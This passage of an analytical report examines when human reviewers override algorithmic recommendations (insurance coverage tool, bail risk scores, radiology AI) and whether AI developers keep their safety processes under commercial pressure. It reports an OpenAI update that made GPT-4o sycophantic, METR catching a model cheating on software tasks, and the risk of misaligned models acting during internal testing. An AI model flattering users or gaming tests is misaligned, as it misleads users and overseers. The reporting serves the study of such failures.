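| Managers set targets of 3 and then 1 per cent | Internal documents described by STAT | Reported, and not yet tested in court |
| naviHealth disciplined or dismissed staff who missed them | Former employees' accounts | Alleged |
| Only doctors refuse coverage, without relying on nH Predict | Sworn statements by naviHealth managers | Disputed by the plaintiffs |
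| nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate | An alleged success rate on appeal | Not supported by that evidence |
| UnitedHealthcare refused far more nursing-facility admissions after 2019 | The company's own data, given to the Senate | Documented, but the cause is unclear |

### How insurers measured their reviewers

The Senate investigators collected more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They asked how each company evaluated and promoted the people who review requests. However, their report cites STAT for UnitedHealthcare's targets, instead of documents they collected. Its conclusion offers a possible reason. Press reports indicate that companies applied much of the pressure informally, which seldom leaves a record.

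The clearest internal evidence comes from CVS. In January 2022 a senior employee listed goals for the year, including the rate at which staff refer requests to doctors. The employee's boss replied that the company wanted to reduce "unnecessary" referrals, and implied that the doctors' denial rate would show whether it had succeeded. This has an innocent explanation, because the denial rate rises when staff approve the obvious cases themselves. If staff refer 100 requests and doctors refuse 40, the rate is 40 per cent. If staff refer only 50 and doctors refuse the same 40, the rate is 80 per cent, with no extra denials. But doctors who know that managers want a high rate can also raise it by refusing more patients, which is the danger the Senate subcommittee points out.

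A CVS plan from 2021 would have created a more direct incentive. If a trial of an AI system for monitoring nursing-facility patients went well, the company intended to set up a medical review team and evaluate the team partly on how much it shortened patients' stays. CVS ended the AI programme in 2023. The plan shows that managers considered rewarding reviewers for shorter stays, but not that they did so.

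At Humana, training may have had a similar effect without any penalty. In two sessions in late 2021, the company asked more than a hundred reviewers to decide a sample request for a long-term acute care hospital, the most expensive kind of recovery care. It then gave a presentation that stressed cost and polled them again. In both sessions, the answer Humana considered correct was to deny the request. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9 per cent in 2020 to 61.4 per cent in 2022. That comparison exaggerates the change because Humana had relaxed its rules during the pandemic, and the rate was 57.3 per cent in 2019.

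UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, which according to the report was the first full year that naviHealth managed them. In 2021, an internal committee also learned that a different automated tool led staff to work faster and refuse more requests. According to the committee's minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that reviewers had previously missed. That may be true, but the minutes don't record whether anyone checked for patients refused by mistake.

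Something besides nH Predict, perhaps a general drive to cut costs, must have contributed to the increase. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate also rose from 43.6 to 71.4 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and from 53.7 to 83.7 per cent for long-term acute care hospitals, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool for either. CVS refused a larger share of nursing-facility requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year from 2019 to 2022, so part of UnitedHealthcare's increase brought it closer to a competitor's rate.

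### What the reversed appeals measure

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on admissions that insurers had refused, based on requests processed in June 2024. A letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) summarises the main findings. UnitedHealthcare refused 66 per cent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers. When patients or their doctors appealed against a refused admission to a skilled nursing facility, the company reversed its decision 99.7 per cent of the time.

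naviHealth's record with people who already lived in nursing homes was particularly poor. It refused them skilled nursing care at a rate nearly 50 per cent higher than other insurers did, and more than three times as often as it refused other members.

A company that reverses almost every decision that patients appeal is either deciding without information it later obtains or applying a standard it won't defend. But the 99.7 per cent figure covers only patients who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases or more help than those who didn't. Some reversals may also reflect new medical records or a wish to avoid outside review. The Senate report suggests that insurers have a reason to settle early, because losing before the independent reviewer can lower a plan's published Medicare quality rating.

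A random sample of denials gives a better idea of the error rate. In a 2022 study, the inspector general examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's rules. The sample covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so the figure can't be applied directly to UnitedHealthcare's nursing-facility decisions. But it shows how far the reversal rate on appeal can be from the share of all denials that were wrong.

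The 2026 reports also concern whether patients could enter a facility, while the targets STAT described were for how long they stayed. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of their admission reviews since May 2023, more than a year before the period the inspector general's data cover. The reports are good evidence that something was wrong with the company's initial denials, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of the 1 per cent target.

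Data on notices that end coverage during a stay would be more useful. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many it had issued each year since 2023, how long patients had stayed before receiving one, and how many appealed and won. They also asked how soon patients who had won an appeal received another notice. The former employees' account would be much stronger if notices clustered around the forecast date, and clustered more closely after managers narrowed the target.

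### Kentucky's bail recommendations

At naviHealth, the forecast, the target and the pressure to save money all began within the same few years, so outsiders cannot separate their effects. Kentucky's courts provide a cleaner comparison. Judges there decide whether defendants must pay to be released before trial, and release without payment counts as lenient bail. Since June 2011, state law has required judges to consider a risk assessment and has recommended lenient bail for defendants scored as low or moderate risk, but not for those scored as high risk.

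In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright uses the line between moderate and high risk as a natural experiment. Two defendants whose scores fall just on either side of it are about equally risky, but only one has a lenient recommendation. Before the law changed in June 2011, judges saw risk scores without any recommendation, so Albright could compare the gap between the two groups before and after the change. If the law had made judges more lenient in general, both groups would have benefited and the gap would have stayed the same.

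The gap widened. In the April 2025 version of the study, Albright estimates that a lenient recommendation made judges 30 to 40 per cent more likely to grant lenient bail in these marginal cases. If they would otherwise have granted it to 30 defendants in 100, the recommendation would raise that to between 39 and 42.

Judges had the score in both periods, so better information about the defendant can't easily explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave them reputational cover. Kentucky's judges stand for election, and a release that ends in a violent crime can become a news story, while a needless detention goes unnoticed. A judge who followed the state's recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it.

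This is McLaughlin and Spiess's model with a recommendation to release rather than detain. A bad release counts less against the judge if she followed the advice, rather than more if she went against it. Suppose she would normally release a defendant with up to a 50 per cent risk of a bad outcome, because she considers wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining someone equally serious. If the recommendation makes a bad release two fifths less serious for her, she will accept a risk of up to 62.5 per cent.

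Reduced blame fits the result well, but other explanations could account for part of it. Judges may have read the recommendation as a statement of what legislators wanted and followed it out of respect for the law. Judges who departed from it also had to give a reason, and although a few words were enough, even that small task may have discouraged busy judges. Albright's data record what judges decided but not how voters or newspapers would have treated them, so the idea that the recommendation shielded judges from blame is inferred from their decisions.

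Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that Kentucky's law changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The changes faded over time as judges returned to their earlier habits. Her results are compatible with Albright's, since a recommendation can strongly affect decisions near the cut-off while changing the statewide total much less.

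The reason the effect faded is less clear. Judges may have found that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped, or they may have stopped paying attention to it. Nobody checked their figures every month or threatened to dismiss them for departing from it. The former naviHealth employees say managers there did both. An employer that keeps applying a penalty can probably sustain an effect that would fade after a one-off reform.

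### Reasons required only for disagreement

An employer can also discourage overrides through the design of a form. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which people officials should consider for enforcement action, such as removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials reportedly have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one.

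The Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation. It could also defend requiring explanations, because they help managers find faults in the tool, just as lenders' reason codes do. But the official has to spend her own time giving an explanation, and only when she disagrees with the tool. If she has a long queue and two cases seem equally doubtful, she can go home earlier by accepting both recommendations.

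Requiring reasons of similar length for agreeing and overriding would remove the difference in writing effort. In the earlier illustrative example of an office that allows overrides with a written reason, a reviewer needs to be about 93 per cent sure of an error before she overrides. If agreeing took just as much writing, that figure would fall to about 71 per cent, with the penalty for a mistake unchanged. However, this would add work to every routine case, and officials might soon paste in the same sentence each time. Requiring reasons for a random share of agreements would take less work.

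The case shows only which choice the form makes easier, not how many decisions the form changed. Showing that would require figures on how often officials reject the tool's recommendations with this form and how often they did so under another design.

### Radiologists in front of a jury

Even an employer that protects every good-faith override can't promise that a court will do the same. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how ordinary people would judge a doctor who had disagreed with an AI system. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a patient's imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan.

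The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each story, but the AI's role varied at random. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI. Others read that an AI system had also found nothing, or that it had detected the problem and the radiologist had disagreed.

When the AI had detected the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. Participants judged the radiologist about as harshly when the AI agreed with her as when there was no AI, so most of the difference came from extra blame for disagreeing with it.

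Some of that extra blame is reasonable, because an alarm from a good system is evidence and a careful radiologist should look again before dismissing it. But the alarm deserves less weight if the system often raises false ones, since following them all would send many healthy people for unnecessary tests. In another version, participants were told how often the AI's positive findings were wrong, and this made them more forgiving of the radiologist who had disagreed with it, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A hospital could therefore give its doctors some protection by measuring its system's false-alarm rate and recording it for use in court.

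The participants read a short description and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts might differ less. The experiment also leaves out cases in which a radiologist rejects a false alarm and spares a patient a biopsy, since those patients have no reason to sue. Doctors therefore face the same one-sided scrutiny as Kentucky's judges, and a radiologist who thinks about a future jury has an incentive to report an abnormality even if she doubts it is there.

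### Which costs the evidence supports

The argument about override thresholds depends on how much a mistaken override would harm the reviewer, how much effort any override takes, and how much following a wrong output would harm her. The evidence is strongest for the first. The juror experiment by Bernstein and colleagues shows that people blame a professional more for the same mistake if she made it against an AI system's advice. Albright's study shows that experienced judges changed real decisions when a recommendation altered who might be blamed. Bernstein and colleagues did not examine how doctors react to the risk of a lawsuit, and Albright did not examine whether people blame judges. Although the studies cover different professions, each provides evidence that the other lacks.

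There is less evidence on effort. The Home Office's form creates the imbalance the argument describes, but there is no data on the result. The better evidence is the data-labelling experiment from the International AI Safety Report, in which participants made fewer corrections when correcting took extra work. They had no careers at stake, so the size of the effect in a government office is unknown.

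naviHealth's target belongs with effort in the formula, as a cap on overrides does, because it penalised every long stay and not only the mistaken ones. The reporting gives good reason to believe that the target existed and that staff feared it. It doesn't establish how many days of care patients lost as a result.

None of these cases tests the third cost, which the earlier comparison of override policies suggested would be the most useful to change. UnitedHealthcare reversed nearly every nursing-facility refusal that patients challenged, but there is no public evidence that a reversal counted against whoever had made or prompted the original decision. If staff faced consequences for long stays but not for reversals, a coordinator would have learned from her own figures to refer more patients and approve fewer. No one recorded how sure reviewers were when they gave way, so the exact thresholds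 have been calculated but not measured.

The documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could provide better evidence. If they include coordinators' individual results, a researcher could check whether the same coordinators approved fewer days beyond the forecast, for patients in similar condition, after the margin shrank from 3 per cent in 2022 to 1 per cent in 2023. A fall would show that the penalty worked as the economists expect. To show that it harmed patients, the researcher would also have to know whether the extra days had been helping them.

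## Whether overrides make decisions better

A penalty that discourages overrides does harm only if the overrides it prevents would have improved decisions. People also overrule systems that were right, so protecting reviewers from such penalties is worthwhile only if their overrides correct more errors than they add.

Suppose the benefits office's system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 files. A caseworker catches 60 per cent of those errors, or 30, and misses the other 20. She also overrides 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19 new errors. The office ends up with 39 errors instead of 50. If she overrode 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, the total would rise to about 68. At about 3.2 per cent, she would add as many errors as she corrects.

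More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. Her overrides reduce the number of errors when

f < h × e/(1 − e).

The limit falls as the system improves. If the system is wrong in only 10 files out of 1,000, the same caseworker does more harm than good once she overrides about 0.6 per cent of the correct recommendations. A reviewer who improved decisions last year could therefore make them worse after an upgrade without changing how she works.

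All errors count as equally bad in this arithmetic, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. A smaller share of correct overrides is enough where following a wrong output does much more harm than a mistaken override, as with recommendations to stop a claimant's payments.

### What an override rate hides

Managers often know how many outputs a reviewer overrides but not how many of those overrides were right. The table shows average results for four caseworkers with the same 1,000 files.

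| Caseworker | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60 per cent of errors, wrongly overrides 2 per cent | 49 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Catches 60 per cent of errors, wrongly overrides 5 per cent | 77.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Overrides 49 files at random | 49 | 2.5 | 46.5 | 94 |

The best and worst of the four have the same override rate, 4.9 per cent. The one who approves everything does better than two of the three who intervene.

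A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large health system as it introduced an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, but only 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled over the study period, which makes the second explanation more worrying, although patients' death rates hardly changed.

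Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the tool's alerts. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91 per cent of the flagged clots. Those who did it for 8 per cent of alerts and those who did it for 45 per cent both accepted 81 per cent, so an override count would not distinguish these two groups. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked at the alerts were bypassing the tool, while those who looked most often were vetting it closely.

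The right override rate also depends on the tool. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* describes software that finds and measures small growths in the lungs. Its output disagreed completely with radiologists' checked reports in 52.3 per cent of cases and partly in another 31.7 per cent. If a hospital had capped overrides of this software at 10 per cent, as some lenders do with credit scores, its doctors would have had to accept many doubtful results.

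### Judges and managers who added errors

To find out whether an override helped, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated this for 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

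Judges differ in how many people they are willing to release and in how well they predict. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

She had detained some of those 80 people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how the whole low-scoring group would behave if released.

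They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is about 132 cases under the judges and 147 with everyone released. The 170 people they detained would therefore have added only about 15 cases, a rate of 9 per cent. This calculation is rough because the 14.7 per cent is an estimate, but it suggests that the judges detained people who were on average safer than the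 ones they released.

The weaker judges' poor scores are hard to explain by other aims, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crime. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

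The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not include. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also read too much into an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no improvement in results. Years of experience did not predict accuracy, but former police officers were less likely to be among the more accurate judges.

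These judges worked in conditions that made it hard to use discretion well. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The study is strong evidence against quick overrides based on little information, but it doesn't show how well the same judges would have decided with half an hour and a defence lawyer who knew the case.

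Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers who often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. They also cite research by Abaluck and colleagues on patients with an irregular heartbeat, which found no measurable justification for most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines.

Managers sometimes override algorithms for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee and could choose whether to use an algorithm's score. About 60 per cent used the score when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42 per cent did when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance to use low scores was associated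 with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, rather than with a belief that the algorithm was flawed.

If managers discard mainly the low scores, the ratings become inflated even though each one seems to have an objective basis. Letting managers adjust the final score did not help. When they could instead change how the algorithm weighted different parts of the customer feedback, 63 per cent used the low rating, and the gap disappeared. The experiment had no correct rating for comparison, so it measures selective use of the algorithm but not accuracy.

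### Screeners and radiologists who caught them

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, did much better with a faulty system. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the child is among those with the highest predicted risk of removal from home.

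For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family did have a history, so some displayed scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. Declining a mandatory investigation required a supervisor's approval, yet when the tool wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, workers declined 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for all calls with that label.

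After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than before, so they were not simply ignoring it. Later events suggest they were right to distrust the understated scores. Among the calls they investigated in the 11-to-15 range, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those with an understated score, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

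De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records and had time to look at them. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who started later might not do as well. The study is a limited test of overrides because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and the correct score is itself only a prediction. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2022, Angelova and colleagues point out that neither this study nor the one on hiring managers can measure how much discretion changed the accuracy of decisions.

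Radiology offers a more direct check, because another doctor can look at the same scan. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports on a study in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, examined 32,501 scans that radiologists had read with help from an AI tool made by Aidoc. The radiologists and the tool disagreed on about 715 scans, or 2.2 per cent. Chest imaging specialists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the radiologist in 88.7 per cent of them.

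That means the radiologists were right in about 634 cases and the tool in about 81. If the hospitals had followed the tool every time, they would have made nearly eight times as many errors on these scans. The specialists agreed with the radiologist in 85.6 per cent of cases where only the tool had reported a clot, and in 89.8 per cent where only the radiologist had.

The specialists belong to the same profession as the radiologists they were judging, and a review of disagreements can't find clots that both the radiologist and the tool missed. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covers an earlier presentation of the research, put the share of disagreements in which the tool was right at 23 per cent instead of 11. Even then, the radiologists were right in about three-quarters of the disagreements.

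Other hospitals might get different results. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers ran an AI tool on 3,316 patients' scans that radiologists had already reported on. Of the 717 patients who had clots, the radiologists missed 60 and the tool missed 23. The radiologists had not seen the tool's output, but if they had and had always kept to their own reading, most of their overrides would have been mistakes.

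A radiologist and an AI tool that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* reports 43 errors by the AI alone, 29 by radiologists alone and 7 by radiologists using the AI. However, in an experiment with 227 radiologists, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, whereas information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same image. The researchers conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a doctor or the AI, rather than to a doctor with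 AI help.

### Harsh marks from a machine

Reviewers also do harm by leaving errors uncorrected, and they may be more likely to do so when a machine made the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The teachers had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI system had.

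When the mark they saw was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave final marks about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. The gap was 22 per cent larger when the mark was labelled as coming from an AI, after allowing for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference. Teachers seem to have taken harsh marking as a sign that the AI was competent. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

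The teachers had little at stake, and they marked one invented exercise with the answers in front of them. Still, many did not fully correct an obvious error, whichever label they saw. This suggests that reviewers would catch fewer errors when the right answer is harder to find. If caseworkers react as these teachers did, they will be slowest to correct the recommendations that hurt claimants most.

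### Why the results differ

Overrides helped most where reviewers had relevant information that the system lacked. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call and could open records showing what the tool had got wrong. The bail judges had a short report, much of which the algorithm had already used. The kind of error matters too. If a tool reads a missing record as zero, a person can find and fix the mistake. But if a defendant with a low risk score later misses court, the algorithm may have made no mistake, because nobody can predict such things reliably. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar distinction between diagnosis, where the answer already exists, and forecasts of what people will do.

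Feedback is also better in medicine. A radiologist can learn from a later scan or the patient's recovery whether she was right, though even this evidence can be ambiguous. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients rescanned within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not found. In 54 per cent of these follow-up scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked. Bail judges learn which of the defendants they release commit crimes, but never which ones they detain needlessly. Experience could therefore easily make a judge more cautious without making her more accurate. Albright's Kentucky study has a related limit, since it shows that recommendations changed judges' decisions but not whether the decisions improved.

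Simple comparisons can also mislead because reviewers don't override cases at random. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice got into trouble 14.8 percentage points more often than those released in line with it. The algorithm had recommended detaining the defendants in the first group because they were riskier, so they would probably have done worse even if every judge had chosen well among them. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the lenient overrides were mistakes. A fair comparison would be with other defendants who had the same scores.

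An office that evaluates overrides only by what happens afterwards will find the mistakes of lenient reviewers and miss those of harsh ones. A bail judge has the same problem, because the judge can learn whether released defendants reoffend but not whether detained defendants would have.

### Whom to protect and what to check

Even a good reviewer is often wrong when she overrides. The caseworker who reduced the office's errors from 50 to 39 made 19 mistaken overrides in 1,000 files. Without good-faith protection, those mistakes could lead her to approve everything, and errors would return to 50.

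Informational overrides, which use facts that the system lacked or got wrong, most deserve protection. An override based only on a hunch deserves less deference, but punishing it would discourage useful overrides too. The office could instead require a second opinion for the kinds of override that have proved unreliable in its own data. It should also require one whenever a caseworker wants to stop payments that the system would continue, because a mistake there does more harm and is less likely to be discovered.

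Angelova and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of the least skilled decision-makers if training can't improve them, but those people are hard to identify. The researchers had more than three years of data and about 600 cases per judge, and still could not measure most individual judges precisely. In the caseworker's 1,000 files, 30 of her 49 overrides were right, or 61 per cent. With so few overrides, her true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 75 per cent, so her manager couldn't be confident that most of her overrides would be right in the long run. If the manager ranked caseworkers after a month, their positions would depend mostly on luck.

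Results for the whole office are more reliable. If the office assigns files at random, it can compare how similar claims turn out under different caseworkers, much as the researchers did with judges. It should also count overrides in each direction separately, because a team that rejects only unwelcome recommendations may still have a normal overall override rate.

A second reader would need much longer to find the caseworker's missed errors than to check her overrides, because the 20 errors she missed are scattered among the 951 recommendations she accepted. Reading all 49 overrides at 12 minutes each would take about ten hours. Reading 100 of the agreements would take another 20 hours and turn up only about two of the missed errors, so the office would have to combine several months of samples to estimate how many she misses. The second reader should not know which answer came from the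 system, because the Greek teachers corrected the same harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The caseworker should hear the result of each check, as she may have no other way to learn which of her doubts were justified.

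## Whether AI developers keep to their safety processes when it costs them

The evidence on whether AI developers keep to their safety processes comes from individual cases, pieced together from company statements, leaks and the accounts of former employees. Each company decides whether to launch a model only a few times a year, and outsiders see little of how it decides, so nobody can check a sample of these decisions the way an office rereads a sample of its caseworkers' files. In each case it helps to know what pressure the company was under, who could say no, what would have been lost by refusing and what happened.

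Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both describe dangerous levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company should have ready when a model reaches them. The companies set these rules for themselves, but SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

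### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the team testing for dangerous capabilities had about a week to finish before a launch date managers had already chosen. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

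The testers did finish, and OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release. The case therefore doesn't show that a dangerous model was released. But if the tests had gone badly, OpenAI would have had to cancel a public event to act on the results.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future systems more capable than people, resigned the same week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, to be used over four years. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise had no yearly schedule, so nobody could identify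 when the company broke it.

Vox then revealed that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he believed this put about 85 per cent of his family's wealth at risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped it and released former employees from the terms. While it lasted, the clause penalised even accurate criticism from the people best placed to describe how OpenAI made its decisions.

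### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. The company's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its checks. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

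Managers had to weigh favourable measurements against the testers' unease, which was only a hunch. They launched the update, a decision the review calls "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it three days later. Refusing would have meant little more than delaying an update to a product that already worked, so the pressure in this case was mild. The testers could comment on the launch but not block it.

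The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had changed the model's training to give some weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. People tend to like being flattered, so asking another group of users whether they liked the new model was a poor way to find the fault.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Under these rules, a tester's hunch formally counts in the decision, though managers still decide how much unease is enough to block a launch.

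### Days to test a model

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster, which is plausible for questions a computer can grade. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

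A year later, outside testers described the same pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some said they now had days for testing where they had once had weeks. Several groups often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they cannot run large tests before launch. Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, wanted to build a harder test of hacking ability, which would have required buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

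Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. AI testers depend on developers for access to models, much as pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for fees. A tester who publishes a harsh report could get less time with the next model, or no access at all.

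At least one tester has published an unfavorable result despite that dependence. METR reported catching OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to *AISN #76*, a summer 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. But published results don't show whether testers softened their findings or missed problems for lack of time.

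Longer tests before launch would also miss part of the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before anyone outside has access to it, as OpenAI's models had just done.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised testing and also said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed this pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

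*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI policy think tank GovAI, compares Anthropic's old commitments with its new ones. The table also draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

| | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied pause if safeguards were not ready for the next capability level | A duty to delay only "highly capable" models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards |
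| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic could lower its own safeguards | Stronger safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry |
| Safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

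Anthropic's main reason is competition. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The two companies that each earn more by cutting review, whatever the other does, face the same problem. Anthropic (2026) also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that a more powerful model was available before they ended.

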